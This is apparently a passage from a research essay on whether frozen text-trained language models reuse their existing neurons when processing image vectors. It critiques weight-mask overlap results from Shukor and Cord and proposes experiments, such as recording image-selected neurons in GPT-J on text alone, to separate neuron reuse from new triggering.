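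Part of the gap may come from comparing different stages of processing. According to *Process then Retrieve* (2026), image vectors are already organised by meaning when they enter the model, while text vectors become organised this way gradually. This agrees with the LatentLens result. The image vector for a horse could therefore carry much the same concept as text about horses, but in a form that the text vectors reach several layers later.

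That would support reuse of the concept, but not necessarily of the neuron. During text training, a neuron in layer 5 received only layer 5 vectors. If a picture gives it a vector more like those in layer 8 or layer 16, it may respond in a way it never did to text. It could then fire on every picture of a horse without ever having fired on the word "horse", even though the image vector has a text-like meaning. Most of the high-scoring neurons in GPT-J are in layers 5 to 10, so this could apply to many of them.

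### Single neurons on pictures and words

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* describes how individual neurons respond to images and text. The researchers recorded activations in LLaVA-1.5, which has 352,256 MLP neurons, using about 23,000 images with detailed descriptions. For each neuron, they took the 50 examples that activated it most. They scaled activations from 0 to 10 and counted an example as multimodal if more than four image vectors scored above 2 and more than two text tokens scored above 3. One neuron responded to ties in both images and text. Another responded to actions, activating strongly on words such as "walking" and "running".

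These recordings would support the reuse of existing neurons if LLaVA's language model had been frozen, but it was trained on pictures, and its neurons could have learned to respond to both pictures and words during that training. Each description also followed its picture in the input, so attention can carry information from the picture to the word "doughnuts", and a neuron that fires there may be responding to that information instead of the word. Running the same descriptions without the pictures would remove this second problem.

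In fact-editing experiments by Fu and colleagues, broad edits to InstructBLIP's picture neurons also changed its text-only answers, which provides some indirect evidence about frozen models.

### Do text and pictures use the same weights?

In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) compared how frozen language models process text, pictures, video and sound. They considered three explanations for why such models can handle inputs other than text. The projection might turn every input into text-like vectors, the model might have separate parts for different kinds of input, or the same weights might work for every kind.

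They found that text and image vectors stay in separate regions of the residual stream throughout the model. To compare which weights matter for each type of data, they used Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input. They ran a few hundred examples of each type through the model and kept the highest-scoring weights as that type's mask. They then measured the overlap between masks with intersection over union (IoU).

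In Vicuna-7B, a mask from pictures and a mask from captions had an IoU of 0.65. The IoU was 0.67 for masks from pictures and sounds, and 0.69 for masks from two sets of pictures. Shukor and Cord conclude that different kinds of input activate similar weights.

These values mean little without the overlap expected by chance. If two unrelated masks each keep a share p of the weights, they have p² in common and together cover 2p − p², so

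IoU = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The IoU expected by chance between two masks is 0.54 when each keeps 70 percent of the weights, and 0.33 when each keeps 50 percent. Shukor and Cord used both settings and do not specify which one their reported IoUs come from. An IoU of 0.65 means that 79 percent of the weights in one mask are also in the other. That is well above the 50 percent expected by chance if the masks keep 50 percent of the weights, but not far above the 70 percent expected if they keep 70 percent.

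Even this comparison is too favourable, because the score includes the size of the weight, which is the same for text and pictures. Suppose each mask keeps half the weights, with 30 percent of the weights so large that they always survive and 30 percent so small that they never do. If the text and picture masks each keep a random half of the remaining 40 percent, they share 30 + 10 = 40 percent of the weights and together cover 60 percent. Their IoU is then 0.67, even though the text and picture activations are unrelated.

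Some of the overlap seems to come from the activations. Shukor and Cord combined masks from many kinds of data into one shared mask, keeping only the weights that every mask had kept. The shared mask worked much better than one based on weight size alone. However, the activations may be similar mainly because a few positions in the residual stream vector hold large numbers for any input, in which case their similarity would not be evidence about concepts.

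### How far the masks are interchangeable

Masks also transfer between kinds of data. When Shukor and Cord used a mask derived from written captions to remove 30 percent of the weights, the model captioned pictures only slightly worse. The shared mask is a harder test because it removed 47 percent. The table gives CIDEr scores for OPT, another text-trained language model.

| Task | Full model | Task's own mask, 50% removed | Shared mask, 47% removed |
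|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for pictures (COCO) | 132.8 | 126.8 | 106.8 |
| Captions for sounds (AudioCaps) | 68.2 | 59.0 | 23.2 |
| Captions for sounds (Clotho) | 35.7 | 31.8 | 8.5 |

With the shared mask, OPT kept 80 percent of its score for pictures but only 34 and 24 percent for sounds. With a mask from the same task, it kept 86 and 89 percent for sounds, even though that mask removed slightly more weights. The weights outside the shared mask evidently matter a great deal for sounds, so masks can overlap heavily and still differ in important ways.

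Another comparison, which Shukor and Cord don't make, bears more directly on the two accounts. The two sets of pictures with an IoU of 0.69 passed through separately trained projections. In variants of LLaVA-1.5, where different sets of pictures pass through the same projection, the IoU between sets was about 0.95, and the overlap between pictures and text was about 0.6. Separately trained projections may therefore send pictures through quite different weights in the same language model, as the trigger account would predict. But the encoders and training tasks also differed between these set-ups, so the projections may not fully explain the lower IoU.

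The masks cover the whole model and all kinds of content. The text and picture masks could overlap almost completely even if the model used entirely different neurons for horses in text and in pictures, because those neurons account for only a tiny fraction of the weights.

In an efficiency experiment in the same paper, Shukor and Cord skipped the MLP for a share of the image vectors from a chosen layer onward, which is the same as ablating all of the MLP's neurons at those positions. Performance fell only slightly, which suggests that much of the neurons' computation at image positions is dispensable, at least while the MLPs stay active in earlier layers and at the remaining positions. This fits the idea that image vectors arrive largely ready for attention to use. It is also compatible with the large effect of ablation in GPT-J, because Schwettmann and colleagues chose the neurons that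 contributed most to one word.

### Could the architecture explain it?

Shukor and Cord attribute the success of frozen models mainly to their architecture. Each layer makes a small addition to the residual stream, so an unusual input can pass through without the layers first converting it into text. Layers also rescale each vector before processing it, so a very long image vector and a short text vector reach the MLP with similar lengths. A neuron therefore responds mainly to the vector's direction.

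Researchers measured the cosine similarity between the average text vector and the average image vector. In Vicuna, it was about 0.1 in the residual stream but 0.45 in what attention adds to the stream. In a frozen variant of LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 0.15 and 0.58. The researchers conclude that the layers, and attention in particular, move the two kinds of vector closer together.

If the architecture alone were enough, the explanation wouldn't need horse neurons learned from text. These experiments can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the learned weights, because all the language models had been trained on text. The higher similarity might also come from a component that attention adds at every position, whatever the input. The learned weights do matter, though. When Shukor and Cord removed 47 percent of OPT's weights at random as a pruning control, its caption score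 on COCO fell to zero, although the architecture was the same.

Text training might instead give a transformer general abilities, such as comparing and combining vectors, that also work on other inputs. The title of a 2021 paper by Lu, Grover and colleagues, *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, expresses this idea. Schwettmann and colleagues cite the paper for a system that gives a pretrained transformer raw pixels instead of an encoder's output, and ask whether similar neurons would appear there. No encoder would have grouped the horses together beforehand, so more of any selectivity for horses would have to come from the transformer. These general abilities would exist before the projection was trained, but they would not include a neuron for horses.

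### Tests that would separate the accounts

Better captions would not show whether the neurons existed before the projection was trained. Lee and colleagues note that GLM-5.2 and the three Qwen3 models they steered all named the animals correctly, and that only intervening inside the models revealed a difference between them. The following tests would examine the neurons more directly.

| Test | Reuse predicts | Trigger predicts |
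|---|---|---|
| Record the picture-selected neurons on text alone | They respond to text about the same thing more than other neurons with similar output words do | They respond no more than those other neurons |
| Train several projections independently | The same picture activates mostly the same neurons | Different neurons with similar output words |
| Shuffle the language model's weights | Picture recognition gets much worse | It suffers less, since many arbitrary neurons would do |

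The recording on text would be the most direct. One would choose neurons using photographs of horses, then run GPT-J without any image on sentences about horses and on similar sentences about cows, bicycles and boats. A neuron's selectivity could be

d = (average activation for horses − average for the others) / standard deviation

measured both on the word "horse" and just before it. The same score on new photographs would show whether the neurons most selective for pictures are also the most selective for text.

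The comparison neurons should be in the same layers and promote horse words equally strongly, but be inactive on horse pictures. Many neurons that promote "horse" may fire on text about horses anyway, so a high d for the chosen neurons would not be enough to show that the projection favours neurons that already responded to horses in text. It would seem to do so if the chosen neurons had an average d of 1.5 and the comparison neurons 0.6. If both groups averaged 0.6, the projection would seem to select neurons only for the words they promote. It could also reuse some neurons and trigger others in new ways.

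A variation would check the mismatch in the early layers by taking GPT-J's own vector for the word "horse" from a middle layer and inserting it at the input, where an image vector would normally go. If the neurons that fire on horse pictures also fired on this vector, but not on ordinary text, the projection would be reusing a text concept through neurons that do something else when the model processes text.

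In the test with several projections, two random sets of 100 neurons from GPT-J's 458,752 would share about 100²/458,752, or 0.02 neurons, by chance, and about 0.1 if all were in layers 5 to 10. A low overlap would count against reuse, but a high overlap would be less conclusive, because some neurons may simply be the easiest way to make the model produce the word "horse", whatever they do on text. When Krojer and colleagues retrained a projection from a different random start, about half of the nearest text words stayed the same. This suggests that separate training runs give similar results, which slightly favours reuse, but they compared vectors, not neurons.

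Training runs by Lee and colleagues suggest a useful time to make such recordings. They trained four projections for Qwen3 with 14 billion weights, varying where the image vectors went in the prompt and whether they could attend to each other in both directions. In every run, the error stayed on a plateau for hundreds of steps and then dropped sharply, at steps 647, 765, 895 and 1,230. The model was already using the image during the plateau, since removing it raised the error from about 0.9 to 4.01. Lee and colleagues suggest that the projection had not yet put the information into a form the frozen model could interpret. If the model reuses its text neurons for images, neurons that respond to horses in text should start to fire on horse pictures at about the time of the drop.

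The four projections ended with similar MMMU-Pro scores (32.5 to 33.6 percent), so they could also be used for a first comparison of neurons. However, they all started from the same initial weights, which could make them more alike than independent projections.

Testing a language model with shuffled weights requires a task other than captioning, because such a model can't write captions. One could train a projection and a small output layer to name the main object in a picture, keeping the transformer between them frozen. One version would use GPT-J's original weights, and the other would have the numbers within each weight matrix shuffled, which keeps the same values but destroys what GPT-J learned. Counting the neurons selective for horse pictures in both versions would show how much of this selectivity arises without any text training. A large drop in accuracy after shuffling would be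 harder to interpret, because a shuffled network may lose information about the picture before it reaches the output, whether or not the original had neurons for horses.
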